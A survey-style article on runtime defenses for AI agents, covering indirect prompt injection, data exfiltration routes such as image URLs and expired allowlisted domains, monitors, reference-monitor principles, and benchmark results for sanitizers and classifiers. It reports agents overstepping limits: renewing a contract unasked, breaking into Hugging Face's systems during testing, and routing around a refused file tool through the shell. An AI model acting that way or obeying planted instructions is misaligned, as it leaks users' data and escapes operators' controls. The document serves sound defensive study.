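# Runtime defenses for AI agents: monitoring, redaction and egress control

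## What can go wrong while an AI agent is working?

Runtime defenses for AI agents are security controls that act while an agent is working on a task. An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by choosing and calling tools in a loop. For example, it might search a database, read the result, open a web page and write an email. Companies use agents to answer customers, process invoices and repair software. Checking the user's request before work starts gives limited protection, because the agent takes in new text at almost every step and any of that text can change what it does next. A runtime control can allow, change or stop a single step before it takes effect, whereas a perimeter control, such as a company firewall, filters traffic at the edge of a network without information about the agent's task.

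### The agent loop

The model itself only produces text. Everything else falls to the harness, the software that gives the model its instructions and context and carries out its tool calls. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle inside OpenAI's coding agent, and Anthropic's documentation for its own agent software describes nearly the same one:

1. A user gives the agent a task. The harness adds the operator's standing instructions and a list of the available tools, with the arguments each one accepts.
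2. The harness sends all of this to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named function with given arguments.
3. If the model has requested a tool call, the harness runs the function.
4. The harness appends the tool response (whatever the function returned) to the earlier text and sends the whole lot back to the model.
5. The model produces another tool call, or a final answer that ends the loop.

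A model's context is the text it works from at each step. It holds the instructions, the task, and every earlier call and response, so it grows as the agent works. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of calls before it answers. When the context nears the model's size limit, the harness replaces older material with a summary. Anthropic warns that the summary may omit specific instructions from early in the conversation, so a safety rule that exists only in the opening prompt could be lost partway through a run.

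The gap between steps 2 and 3 of the loop is useful to a defender because the model has issued a call that hasn't run yet. In that gap, Anthropic's software lets developers attach "hooks", pieces of ordinary code that can block or rewrite the call.

### A support agent and a poisoned ticket

Suppose a company's support agent has four tools. `read_ticket` returns the text of a customer's message, `get_customer` returns a customer's record, `http_get` fetches a web page, and `send_email` sends an email. An employee asks the agent to answer a ticket about a parcel that has not arrived. Normally the agent reads the ticket, looks up the order in the customer's record, fetches the courier's tracking page and emails the customer an update.

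Now suppose the ticket also contains an instruction, hidden from human readers, to send the customer's record to an outside address. Anyone can write to a support desk, so an attacker needs no special access to plant it. `read_ticket` returns the full text and the harness appends it to the context, which now contains both the employee's instruction and the attacker's. If the model follows the attacker's instruction, the agent calls `get_customer`, as it would have done anyway, and then calls `send_email` to send the record to the attacker's address. Both calls are well formed, and the agent has permission to use both tools.

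An attacker can redirect an agent without talking to it by hiding instructions in content the agent reads. This is called indirect prompt injection. If it works, it can lead to exfiltration, the movement of protected data to a place not authorized to hold it.

A model may obey instructions in a support ticket because they reach it in the same sequence of tokens (the units of text that a model processes) as its operator's instructions, and models cannot reliably rank instructions by where they came from. Willison (2025), the programmer who popularized the term "prompt injection", gives this explanation in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre takes much the same view. Its *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* lists the usual remedies, such as detecting injections or training models to give real instructions priority, and objects that all of them try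 to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has none. It suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a program that an outsider can trick into misusing its powers. On that view, defenders should put at least as much effort into limiting what the model can do as into preventing it from being tricked.

Injected instructions appear on the open web. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) reports that Google scanned an archive of public pages and found 32% more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025. Some of the injections found by Google and the security company Forcepoint were harmless pranks, and neither company found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

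The success rate of such attacks varies widely by model. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made over 271,000 attempts against 13 models. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent carried out the harmful action and met set criteria for concealing it. About 3% of attempts (8,648) succeeded, with rates between 0.5% and 8.5% depending on the model. Contestants had the advantage of seeing the agent's whole conversation, which someone filing a support ticket could not do, but that person could file many tickets. If attempts were independent, which is a generous simplification, a 0.5% success rate would give an attacker roughly a 39% chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts.

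### Five points where a control could act

The attack on the support agent passes through several places where a control could stop it.

1. The ticket's text. Before the model reads what `read_ticket` returned, a filter can remove the planted sentence.
2. The call's arguments. When the model requests `send_email`, a filter can cut the customer's record out of the body. The email still goes to the stranger, with nothing in it worth having.
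3. The decision to run the call. The harness can refuse because the recipient is not the customer's address on file, or it can hold the call until the employee approves it.
4. The network connection. If the agent tries to pass the data out through `http_get`, a control on outbound traffic can check the destination against an allowlist, a list of permitted destinations with everything else denied.
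5. The record of the whole run. A person or a second model following the sequence of calls can notice that a question about a parcel has turned into an email full of personal data, and halt the agent.

These controls need different information. A filter on the ticket has to recognize a malicious sentence in any wording, while an allowlist needs only the destination address. But an allowlist can miss a record sent with `send_email`, which probably goes through the company's own mail server, a permitted destination. Whoever watches the run has to halt the agent before the email is sent, because halting it afterward does not bring the record back.

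### Three conditions for data theft

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination that makes this kind of data theft possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. The support agent gets private data through `get_customer`, reads untrusted content through `read_ticket`, and can send data out through `send_email`.

The theft fails if any one of the three is missing. Without access to customer records, the agent may still follow the planted sentence, but it has no record to send. If only employees can write tickets, and the agent reads nothing else from outside, the stranger has nowhere to plant the sentence. If the agent cannot send anything out, the data stays where it is even if the agent reads the ticket, fetches the record and tries to send it.

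The removal has to be thorough, however. Deleting `send_email` is not enough while the agent keeps `http_get`, because a request for a web page can carry data to whoever runs the site. Willison counts loading an image, or showing the user a link to click, among the possible exits. The Hacker News' *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites* (2026) describes an attack that used no sending tool in the ordinary sense. Researchers at Miggo Security showed that a malicious invitation could lead Gemini, Google's assistant, to write a summary of the user's private meetings into a new calendar event, which the attacker could read in many company setups. The attack no longer works, but removing only the tools meant for sending data would not have stopped it.

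`http_get` also brings in untrusted content, so a company that vets its tickets but lets the agent browse freely still exposes the agent to it.

A support agent needs tickets, customer records and a way to reply, so companies narrow a condition where they cannot remove it, for instance by letting `send_email` write only to the customer's address on file. Willison lists more than a dozen products with flaws of this type and says that the vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. A vendor can do this only for its own product, so a user who connects tools from several suppliers can bring the three conditions back together without noticing.

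The test also covers only data theft. An agent that can't send data out can still delete files or make a payment on a stranger's instruction if it has the tools to do so. Help Net Security describes planted instructions for both.

### The same harm with no attacker

An AI agent can fail without any hidden instruction. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that a coding assistant could not find its configuration file during a routine code review. It scraped the variables stored on the PC instead and leaked live passwords.

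OpenAI's guide for companies, *Agent security in the enterprise* (August 2026), describes a hypothetical case that is harder to call a malfunction. An agent that processes invoices discovers that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and tries to renew the subscription so that its work can continue. The vendor may be approved and the amount within the limit, so each component permits the payment, but nobody asked the agent to commit the company to a contract.

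Persistence makes this worse. When the harness denies a tool call, the model receives a rejection message, and according to Anthropic it typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. A user wants the model to try another approach when a file has moved, but less so when the obstacle is deliberate. In July 2026, persistence led agents that OpenAI was testing to break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

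The support agent could leak a record in the same way. If the courier's tracking page fails to load, the agent might email the courier's help desk instead and paste in the customer's entire record to identify the parcel. A filter on the ticket's text wouldn't prevent this, because the ticket contains nothing malicious. A filter on the tool call's arguments could still cut the email down to a tracking number, and a rule about recipients could block it.

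### Reachable surface and blast radius

OpenAI's guide uses three terms to describe how much damage an agent could do, whatever the cause. The reachable surface is what the agent has available before any controls are applied, including the records and systems it can get into, what it can do there, and where it can send things. The effective blast radius is the harm that remains possible after security controls are applied. The maximum completed effect is the most consequential outcome the agent can produce before a person or another system has to make an independent decision.

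The support agent can reach every ticket, every customer record, any web page and any mailbox in the world. Requiring an employee to approve each email would reduce the possible damage less than one might hope, because the agent could still read any record and call `http_get` without approval. OpenAI makes the same point about a very similar agent that summarizes customer cases and drafts replies. Approval limits what that agent sends, but it does not undo what the agent has read or close other permitted paths. A tighter setup would have `get_customer` return only the record that belongs to the ticket, limit `http_get` to the courier's site and limit `send_email` to the address on file. The agent could then still send a wrong or misleading email to one customer, and send the courier whatever data a request can carry.

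Many companies already use two older controls that can stop data from leaving their systems. Egress filtering inspects traffic leaving a network and blocks whatever the rules do not permit. A typical setup lets only a few chosen servers make outbound connections. Data loss prevention (DLP) tools look for sensitive data, such as card numbers or confidential files, while people or programs store, use or send it. When content matches a rule, the tool can block the transfer or alert the security team.

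### How researchers measure attacks and defenses

Blast radius is a matter of judgment, and OpenAI gives no formula for it. Researchers who compare defenses run an agent through a set of tasks, with and without attacks, and count. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, a test suite with 97 realistic tasks, use three measures that have become common:

- Benign utility is the share of tasks that the agent completes when no attack is present.
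- Utility under attack is the share of user tasks that it completes when an attack is present.
- Attack success rate is the share of attacked tasks in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal.

The small print differs between papers. Debenedetti and colleagues count a task towards utility under attack only if the agent also avoids the attacker's side effects, while Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, count any user task that the agent solves with the injection present. For attack success, *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) gives an explicit formula:

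$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{|S_a|} \sum_{s \in S_a} \mathbb{1}\left[G_s(C(s))\right] \times 100\%$$

Here $S_a$ is the set of attacked scenarios, $C(s)$ is the list of tool calls that the agent executed in scenario $s$, and $G_s$ is a test of whether those calls achieve the attacker's goal. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if they do and 0 otherwise. The test covers each call's arguments as well as the tool's name. The support agent also calls `send_email` when it is not under attack, so only the recipient and the body distinguish a theft from a reply.

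Two more measures apply to any control that raises flags, such as a filter that scans tickets. Precision is the share of its flags that are correct, and recall is the share of malicious items that it flags.

In a worked example, the support agent receives 100 clean tickets and 100 poisoned ones. A filter scans all 200 in the background without blocking anything and raises 80 flags.

| Measure | Count | Value |
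|---|---|---|
| Benign utility | agent answers 85 of 100 clean tickets | 85% |
| Utility under attack | agent answers 70 of 100 poisoned tickets | 70% |
| Attack success rate | agent sends out the record on 20 of 100 poisoned tickets | 20% |
| Precision | 76 of the filter's 80 flags are correct | 95% |
| Recall | filter flags 76 of 100 poisoned tickets | 76% |

If the agent both answered the customer and leaked the record on 12 of the poisoned tickets, utility under attack falls to 58% by AgentDojo's stricter rule.

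An attack success rate means little without the task completion rate, since attacks never succeed against an agent that refuses every task. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark that used a language model to judge whether attacks succeeded, found an average success rate of 19.6%. The rate for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, was only 8.4%, but the share of tasks it completed dropped from 75.0% to 52.6% when attacks were present.

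Precision depends on how common attacks are. The filter in the example wrongly flags 4 of 100 clean tickets, so most of its flags are correct when half the tickets are poisoned. On a real support desk, only one ticket in a thousand might be poisoned. Out of 100,000 tickets, the same filter would then catch 76 of the 100 poisoned ones, keeping its recall at 76%. But it would also raise about 4,000 false alarms, so fewer than one flag in fifty would be correct.

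## What do controls inside the agent see that a perimeter misses?

The support agent uses `http_get` to fetch the courier's tracking page, normally at a URL ending in a parcel number. Suppose a planted instruction makes the agent request a URL on the same site ending in the customer's name, phone number and home address. The company's firewall would probably allow both requests, because both go to a permitted site and encryption hides the rest of the URL. Code inside the harness receives the full URL before encryption, along with the employee's question about a parcel, so it has enough information to tell the two requests apart.

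### One call, five controls

A network firewall allows or blocks connections, mostly by address. A web application firewall (WAF) inspects requests for signs of attack before they reach a website. An API gateway is a shared entrance to a company's services that checks who is calling and what they are requesting. A hook is code that runs inside the harness just before a tool call. An operating-system monitor records what programs do on a machine, such as opening files, starting other programs and making connections.

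The table compares what a control inside the agent and a perimeter can each learn about a single `http_get` call to the courier. In this example, the agent runs on the company's own server and the connection is encrypted.

| Information | Network firewall | WAF | API gateway | Hook in the harness | Operating-system monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Address | Yes, usually only the site | Only for requests to the website it protects | Yes, if the call passes through it | Yes, in full | Yes, usually only the numeric address |
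| Payload | No, unless it decrypts traffic | Only for requests to the website it protects | Yes, if the call passes through it | Yes, before encryption | Usually only in encrypted form |
| Tool name and arguments | No | No | Only if it handles tool calls as well as web requests | Yes | No |
| User's task | No | No | Only if the harness sends it along | Yes, from the conversation | No |
| Origin of the data | No | No | No | Only if the harness keeps track | Which files a program opened, but not which text influenced the model |
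| Processes started | No | No | No | No | Yes |

The company's WAF barely helps here because it inspects incoming requests, and this one is outgoing. It might inspect the poisoned ticket when someone submits it through a web form, but the ticket is ordinary prose, without the malformed code that a WAF usually looks for.

A gateway helps only with traffic that goes through it. Datadog, a company that sells monitoring software, found agents on its own systems that contacted model providers directly instead of using the approved gateway. Levine, Lejeail and Mooney add in *What we learned about AI agent security by monitoring our agents* that an application's logs may contain an agent's final call without the prompt, document or tool response that led to it. An investigator reading those logs would know that the support agent had contacted the courier, but not that the instructions for what to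 send had come from a stranger's ticket.

The hook also misses some activity, because it receives the request to run `http_get` but no record of what the function does afterward. If the function starts another program, only the operating-system monitor records that.

When an agent runs on a provider's servers, the company's firewall and monitors may have nothing to record. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of ShadowLeak, an attack that researchers demonstrated on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent while it was connected to a Gmail inbox. The request that carried the data out came from the provider's servers, so the user's browser and the company's machines might have no record of it. The attack worked every time in the researchers' repeated controlled tests.

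### A leak through a trusted domain

In September 2025 the security company Noma published a flaw in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for agents that work with customer records. *ForcedLeak* (Nytro, 2025), a repost of Noma's report, describes a demonstration by Noma's researchers. They planted instructions in a website contact form, and Salesforce stored the text in the customer database. When an employee later asked the agent to deal with the enquiry, the agent also collected the email addresses of other sales contacts and put them into the URL of an image in its reply. Displaying the reply loaded the image, and the request for it carried the email addresses out.

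Salesforce's content security policy, which tells the browser which sites a page may load images from, would have blocked a request to an unknown site. But one domain on the policy's list had expired, and Noma bought it for as little as $5, according to The Hacker News (2025). The request then went to an approved address that Salesforce no longer owned.

Any control that judges traffic only by its destination will classify traffic to a trusted domain as legitimate. An O'Reilly article on agent security claims that every security control did so, but this goes further than Noma's report, which describes how one list failed and does not test a company's other controls.

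The contents of the image request showed the leak. The employee had asked for a reply to one person, but the image's address contained other people's email addresses. A filter on the agent's reply could have compared it with the records the agent had just read and removed the image before the browser displayed anything. Noma, which offers help with agent security, recommends cleaning agents' output, strict limits on tool calls and real-time detection. It says these controls would have prevented the leak but reports no test of that claim. A hook on tool calls alone would have had less evidence of the leak, because looking up sales contacts is part of the agent's job and the data left in a reply instead of a tool call.

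Salesforce also recovered the expired domain and, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*, began enforcing a list of trusted web addresses for its agents. These perimeter changes close this route, but they would not stop an attack through a trusted domain that still belongs to its rightful owner.

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, could let data out through an approved domain. As Reddy and Gujral (2025) describe it in *EchoLeak*, the request carrying the data went to a permitted Microsoft Teams address, and the Teams service then contacted the attacker's server on the browser's behalf. The domain on the allowlist did belong to Microsoft, but an approved service that fetches other addresses on request extends the list to the whole web. Microsoft fixed the flaw before the researchers published it and found no evidence that anyone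 had used it against customers.

EchoLeak also weakens the case for controls inside the application. Copilot had a classifier meant to detect planted instructions in incoming content and a filter meant to remove outside links from replies. Both processed the relevant text but failed to catch it.

### Controls that fail along with the agent

A control inside the application depends on the software it restrains. Datadog Security Labs' *Malicious Coding Agent Skills and the Risk of Dynamic Context* (2026) shows one way this can go wrong. It describes a malicious "skill", a package of instructions that equips a coding agent for a particular job. The researchers found the skill in a public code repository, where it posed as a leaderboard for users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It told the agent to upload the user's GitHub token, a credential that can give access to private code. The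 researchers ran the skill with Claude Opus 4.6 and redirected the upload to their own domain. The model recognized the attempted theft and refused.

The researchers then modified the skill to send the token out through a Claude Code feature. This feature lets a skill include commands that the harness runs while preparing the text for the model, for example to add the latest changes to a project. The harness had already run the commands by the time the model received the text and said it would not execute the skill. Levine and colleagues, also writing for Datadog, describe the skill found in the wild as if it had worked this way from the start, but the Datadog Security Labs report shows that the researchers added those commands.

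The model's refusal came too late to matter. A hook that waits for the model to request a tool call would probably have failed too, because the model had not requested one. An operating-system monitor could have recorded a process reading the credential and opening a connection, and an outbound allowlist could have blocked the connection to the unfamiliar server. Administrators can also turn the feature off for most skills, but attackers may still have earlier opportunities. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) examines code that can run after a developer marks a project as trusted but before they type anything.

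An agent can also get around a control when nobody is attacking it. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI, all running the same OpenAI model. Claude Code and Gemini CLI have a web-fetching tool that checks the destination first. But all three agents can also run shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system, and a shell command reached an internal address without that check. The researchers showed this by replacing the model with a script, so the result does not depend on the model's behavior.

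When the model chose what to do, Codex CLI's agent reached the internal address in all five runs and Gemini CLI's in one. Claude Code's agent never tried, which the paper attributes to the model's choice and not to any protection in the harness. File access had the same gap. Gemini CLI's file tool refused to write outside the project folder even with approval prompts switched off, but the model wrote the file through the shell in all five runs, in four of them after the file tool had refused. Five runs is a small sample, but one is enough to show that an agent can get around one tool's refusal by using another.

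The control may also contain bugs. In *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) audited the source code of OpenClaw, an agent that people install on their own computers. The audit covered the code between the model and the machine, including the parts that build prompts, load skills, run tools, open network connections and check permissions. Every part runs with the full privileges of the user who started the agent, and no internal boundary stops a fault in one part from affecting the others. An agent with a well-behaved model can still do harm if, for example, its permission check runs after the action it was meant to stop.

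Zhang and colleagues collected 446 security advisories that OpenClaw published between late January and mid-May 2026, each with the faulty code. Of these, 146 were rated high or critical in severity, and the largest group, 77 advisories, involved bypassing authorization. The researchers wrote new rules for two code-scanning tools from 229 of the advisories and tested them on the 217 later ones. With their standard rules, the scanners flagged something in an affected file for 21.7% and 13.8% of the later advisories. The new rules raised these rates to 66.8% and 75.1%, respectively.

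The scanners did much worse on OpenClaw's current code. They produced more than 7,000 flags, and of the 50 that the researchers checked by hand, only six matched the kind of flaw the rule described. The flags therefore take a lot of work to check, and their total is not a count of real vulnerabilities. The study also covers only one product, and a project that publishes its flaws will look worse than one that doesn't. But the 446 advisories describe real flaws with fixes, which is strong evidence that an agent's permission checks can be as buggy as any other software.

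### Two positions and an old test

People who want controls in the application argue that security depends on knowing what the agent is doing and why. Whether the support agent should send a phone number to the courier depends on what the employee asked for, which a monitor can't learn from an encrypted connection. Inside the harness, the agent's request is still a function name with labeled arguments, so a few lines of code can check it. By the time the request reaches the perimeter, it is a stream of bytes, and any rule about it has to be cruder.

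Advocates of outside controls reply that a fooled or faulty agent cannot be relied on to report what it does. *Kairos* (2026) proposes a monitor on the host machine that handles everything going into and out of the agent's isolated environment. It argues that monitors placed where the harness dispatches tool calls cover only the actions that an agent declares. Datadog's test supports this objection, because the harness ran commands that the model never issued.

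Computer security has had a test for this kind of dispute since 1972, when James Anderson's report for the US Air Force set out three requirements for a reference monitor, the component that decides whether a program may use a resource. The monitor must handle every access a program makes, be safe from unauthorized tampering, and be small enough for people to verify that it works correctly.

Li and colleagues conclude that safety rules written into an agent's prompt fail on three counts: the model may ignore them, an attacker's text can compete with them, and nobody can prove what the model will do with them. Enforcing the rules in ordinary code works better, but how much better depends on where the code runs.

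A check inside one tool fails the requirement to be **always invoked** if the agent has another tool that can do the same thing. A hook on every tool call covers more, but it can still miss what the harness does by itself. Controls outside the agent also have gaps. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) describes rules in the operating system's kernel, its privileged core, that block all of a tool's network connections except one to a program that checks its requests. The paper notes that these rules do not cover effects that need no network connection from the tool. For example, if the support agent saved a customer's record in a shared folder, and another program uploaded that folder to the web, the record would get out without breaking the rules.

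A control that runs with the agent's own privileges is not tamper-proof, because the agent may be able to change it. Li and colleagues found that all three coding agents they tested could overwrite their own settings file when approval prompts were off, but did not test whether the program would then obey the new settings. Codex CLI can use a second model to review actions, but it stores the reviewer's verdict in a file that the agent can write to. Moving the control into a separate process with its own permissions would prevent such interference, as long as the agent doesn't have administrator rights over that process.

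A control should be small enough to verify, and a rule that compares an email's recipient with the address on file takes only a few lines of code. Inside the agent's process, however, the rule works only if the surrounding code runs it at the right moment and acts on the result. OpenClaw had 16,433 JavaScript and TypeScript files when Zhang and colleagues scanned it, and nobody is going to verify all of them. Controls outside the process have a similar problem because they usually rely on an operating system, and the Linux kernel has tens of millions of lines. The kernel has had decades of scrutiny, which is valuable but doesn't prove it correct. *Kairos* assumes that its monitor is small and tamper-proof.

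Controls outside the agent meet these requirements better, but they still lack the information needed for a good decision. Where a control runs and what information it receives are separate choices, so the two sides are partly arguing about different things. *Causality Laundering* (2026) describes a monitor that runs in its own process and relays tool calls between the agent and its tools. It receives the structured arguments, as a hook would, but the agent can't access its rules. The paper claims that this design has all three of Anderson's properties. However, every call goes through the monitor only if the agent has no other route to the tools. A kernel rule like the one in *Stop Means Stop* could enforce that for network traffic.

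The user's task is harder to make available outside the agent. A separate monitor must get the task from somewhere, and if it comes from the harness, a compromised harness can supply a false one. For the support agent, the company's ticket system could report to the monitor which ticket the employee opened. The monitor could then look up the customer's address without relying on anything the agent reports.

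### Close to the effect

OpenAI's guide for companies advises placing a control as close as possible to the effect it limits. A payment system should enforce the spending limit itself, and a code repository should block unsafe changes. The guide warns that a harness does not by itself provide isolation, and that an agent with a shell and unrestricted network access can bypass higher-level controls.

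The support agent's customer database and mail server should therefore enforce the limits on records and recipients themselves. Each is an enforcement point, a place in the software or network that carries out a decision to allow or block. The mail server's rule would work even if an attacker took over the entire harness, as long as the harness cannot change the address on file or reach another mail server. The rule could not verify that the email's text was accurate, so a check with access to the conversation would still be useful.

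OpenAI also separates enforced controls from advisory checks. An enforced control stops the action, as when a policy blocks an unapproved destination. An advisory check only makes a recommendation. For example, a second model might flag an odd draft email for a person to review. According to the guide, an advisory check should never be the only protection against something that must not happen automatically.

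The O'Reilly article argues that the check on an action must be ordinary code, because a trick that works on one model could also work on a second. Its example is an invoice agent with a limit of $50,000. If someone tricks the agent into approving $1.2 million, the code rejects the payment regardless of why the agent proposed it. The article acknowledges that some judgments, such as whether an email is a phishing attempt, can't be reduced to a rule. For those, it recommends human review and making actions reversible.

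Current products let a model's judgment block a call. Li and colleagues gave the model-based monitors in Claude Code and Codex CLI a series of harmless actions. Codex CLI's monitor approved all 30, while Claude Code's approved 14 of the 15 that reached it and wrongly refused the other. The refusal came with a message that the agent could try another tool. Such a message helps when the monitor is wrong, but after a correct refusal it may lead the agent to a tool with no check on it, and then only a limit at the mail server or the database would still apply.

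## How are tool responses cleaned before the model reads them?

If the mail server blocks an email that would send a customer's record to a stranger, the theft fails, but the attacker's planted instruction stays in the agent's context. The agent may spend the rest of the run working for the attacker and never answer the customer. *SPILLWAY* (2026), which describes a layered defense for agents that use tools, gives this as a reason to clean tool responses as well as block harmful calls.

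### Three treatments for a poisoned ticket

Suppose the poisoned ticket contains an order number, a report that the parcel is late and a request for a refund if it is lost, along with the hidden sentence asking for the customer's record.

The simplest treatment is to mark the ticket as untrusted, which researchers call spotlighting. The harness puts delimiters (special characters or labels) around the text and tells the model to treat everything between them as data. The hidden sentence still reaches the model, so the protection depends on the model following that instruction.

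The harness can instead pass the ticket to a classifier, a model trained to label text as malicious or safe. If the classifier flags the ticket, the harness withholds all of it. The agent then sees neither the hidden sentence nor the order number, so the customer waits until a person steps in. A customer whose clean ticket is flagged by mistake has to wait too.

Rewriting removes the hidden sentence and keeps the useful part of the ticket. A second language model, the sanitizer, returns a cleaned copy, and the agent answers the customer as usual. The refund request is also a request for action, so the sanitizer has to judge which requests to keep. Bhagwatkar and colleagues prompt their sanitizer to remove injections that tell the agent to do something unrelated to the user's task. The prompt in *CausalArmor* (2026), another defense against planted instructions, is stricter and keeps only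 facts relevant to the user's request. A sanitizer with that prompt might well delete the refund request. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) parses the tool response instead of passing on the raw text. For a ticket, that could mean giving the agent only an order number and a type of complaint.

*INFUSE* compares delimiters, classifiers and paraphrasing, a crude form of rewriting. The researchers chose 20 attacks and up to ten tasks on which agents were especially vulnerable, and ran them on five mostly small models. Without a defense, 58.2% of attacks succeeded. Delimiters lowered this to 25.7% and made every model less vulnerable, but Gemma-3-12B's task completion rate fell by 18.3 percentage points. Paraphrasing lowered attack success only to 41.9% and made two models more vulnerable. A paraphrase is supposed to preserve the meaning of a text, including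 any planted instructions.

The two classifiers, Qwen Guard and Llama Guard, did poorly, leaving attack success at about 44%. However, their makers designed them to catch unsafe chat messages, which look quite different from an instruction buried in a file. An explicit warning about injections, placed in the agent's own prompt, beat all of these methods, with an attack success rate of 14.3%.

### The minimizer and the sanitizer

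Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested a more careful form of rewriting. Their defense has two filters, each of them a language model with a fixed prompt. The sanitizer works on tool responses. The minimizer works on tool calls and removes data that the tool does not need from the arguments. Both run at every turn of the agent loop:

1. The agent proposes a call to a tool $T$ with arguments $I$.
2. The minimizer $F_I$ receives the arguments, the user's task $U$ and the tool's description $D$. It returns reduced arguments, $I' = F_I(I, U, D)$.
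3. The harness runs the tool with the reduced arguments and gets a response, $O = T(I')$.
4. The sanitizer $F_O$ receives the response, the task and the reduced arguments. It returns a cleaned response, $O' = F_O(O, U, I')$.
5. The agent receives only $O'$. It proposes another call or finishes.

The sanitizer's prompt also tells it to keep the original format and to leave personal data alone, because the minimizer protects that data. Both filters treat the user's task as fully trusted. This is reasonable for the support agent as long as the task comes from the employee and not from the ticket.

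The main test used AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as the agent. It covered 949 attacked cases in banking, travel, office work and the chat program Slack. The table gives the results for the two filters, delimiters, and a classifier trained to detect injections.

| Defense | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.02% | 50.01% | 57.69% |
| Delimiters | 71.66% | 55.64% | 41.65% |
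| Injection classifier | 41.49% | 21.14% | 7.95% |
| Minimizer | 70.01% | 50.03% | 18.15% |
| Sanitizer | 74.09% | 69.15% | 0.00% |
| Minimizer and sanitizer | 58.41% | 58.59% | 0.00% |

The classifier blocked more attacks than the minimizer, but it also stopped the agent from doing much of its work. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* proposes accounting for this by dividing the attack success rate by utility under attack. For the results in the table, this gives about 115 successful attacks per 100 completed tasks with no defense, 38 with the classifier and 36 with the minimizer, so the classifier is no better than the minimizer by this measure.

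The sanitizer alone had already stopped every attack, so adding the minimizer prevented no more, and it lowered benign utility by almost 16 points. Some of the loss came from the minimizer changing arguments that it should not have changed. In one task, the agent requested the prices of four hotels from a tool. The minimizer judged the hotels' suitability unclear and replaced their names with those of famous hotels, such as the Ritz Paris and the Savoy. Still, AgentDojo may understate the minimizer's value, since it does not test for leaks that happen without an attacker, such as when a support agent pastes a whole customer record into an email to the courier.

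The sanitizer's effect on benign utility is less certain than it appears in the table. Benign utility with the sanitizer is 67.68% in a more detailed table in the same paper, so the loss is somewhere between 9 and 15 points. Bhagwatkar and colleagues examined nine tasks that the agent failed more often with the sanitizer on. They attributed the failures in two tasks to the sanitizer deleting necessary content, and those in the other seven to the agent's own mistakes. They also report that the sanitizer caught 99.53% of attacks and never misclassified a clean response, which is hard to reconcile with the two deletions.

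The paper's abstract claims "perfect security" on all four benchmarks, and the results do not quite support that:

- On τ-bench, which simulates conversations between a user and an agent with tools, the researchers added data-stealing attacks. The sanitizer cut attack success from 56.09% to 0%, and benign utility rose from 51.73% to 59.09%. The injection classifier also reached 0%, but the agent then completed only 6.90% of tasks.
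- On InjecAgent, which feeds agents prewritten tool responses, attack success fell from 8.30% to 0.30% with the basic attacks. With a supposedly enhanced version it fell from 3.80% to 0%.
- On Agent Security Bench, the sanitizer left 16.33% of attacks successful, down from about 70%.

The researchers attribute the 16.33% to the benchmark's choice of attacks. Several of the attacker's tools do something harmless or return harmless-looking text. The sanitizer lets that text through, and the benchmark counts any use of those tools as a successful attack. InjecAgent has a similar problem. One of its planted instructions, in an email the user asked the agent to read, is a request to give an emergency vehicle priority at certain intersections. Without a policy to consult, a sanitizer has little basis for deciding that the request is hostile.

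Rewriting is slow because the sanitizer has to write out each tool response again. The AgentDojo tasks without attacks took 511 seconds with no defense, 1,697 with the sanitizer and 2,384 with both filters. The median number of output tokens per task rose from 271 to 723 with the sanitizer. Bhagwatkar and colleagues report that CaMeL, a system that restricts what an agent may do through a custom program interpreter, is even slower. On two of AgentDojo's four sets of tasks, with attacks present, CaMeL took 2.5 times as long as the sanitizer. Without attacks, CaMeL took 839 seconds and the sanitizer took 700.

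### Faults in the benchmarks

A defense may appear to block every attack because the attacks are weak or the scoring is flawed, and Bhagwatkar and colleagues found both problems. In some AgentDojo tasks, the planted text overwrites information that the agent needs. In one task, the agent must pay a bill, but the attack replaces the amount and the account number, so the agent cannot pay it even if it ignores the attacker. In another, the agent must send Alice a summary of an article. The scoring requires her inbox to grow by exactly one message, so an agent that sends the summary fails if it also sends the attacker's message.

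After the researchers corrected such faults, utility under attack without a defense rose from 60.87% to 72.19%. (These figures come from a different standard attack than the one in the table above.) The correction also removed an apparent benefit of the sanitizer. Utility under attack had been about seven points higher with the sanitizer on the original tasks, but on the corrected tasks it was nearly the same with the sanitizer (72.59%) as without it (72.19%). The sanitizer still lowered utility by about 15 points when there was no attack.

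Agent Security Bench had a more serious fault. The agent plans its work and chooses tools for each step, but the benchmark then adds the attacker's tool even if the agent didn't select it. An attack counts as successful when the agent uses that tool, so adding it inflated the success rate. When the researchers stopped forcing the tool on GPT-4o, attack success without a defense fell from about 70% to 9.25%, and with the sanitizer it was 2.58%.

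This explanation fits some models better than others. Llama 3.3 70B fell only from 62.58% to 52.92% after the same correction. The researchers note that this model tends to call every available tool at every step, probably including the attacker's. This habit also gave it a perfect usefulness score, because the benchmark checks only which tools an agent called, not their order or results.

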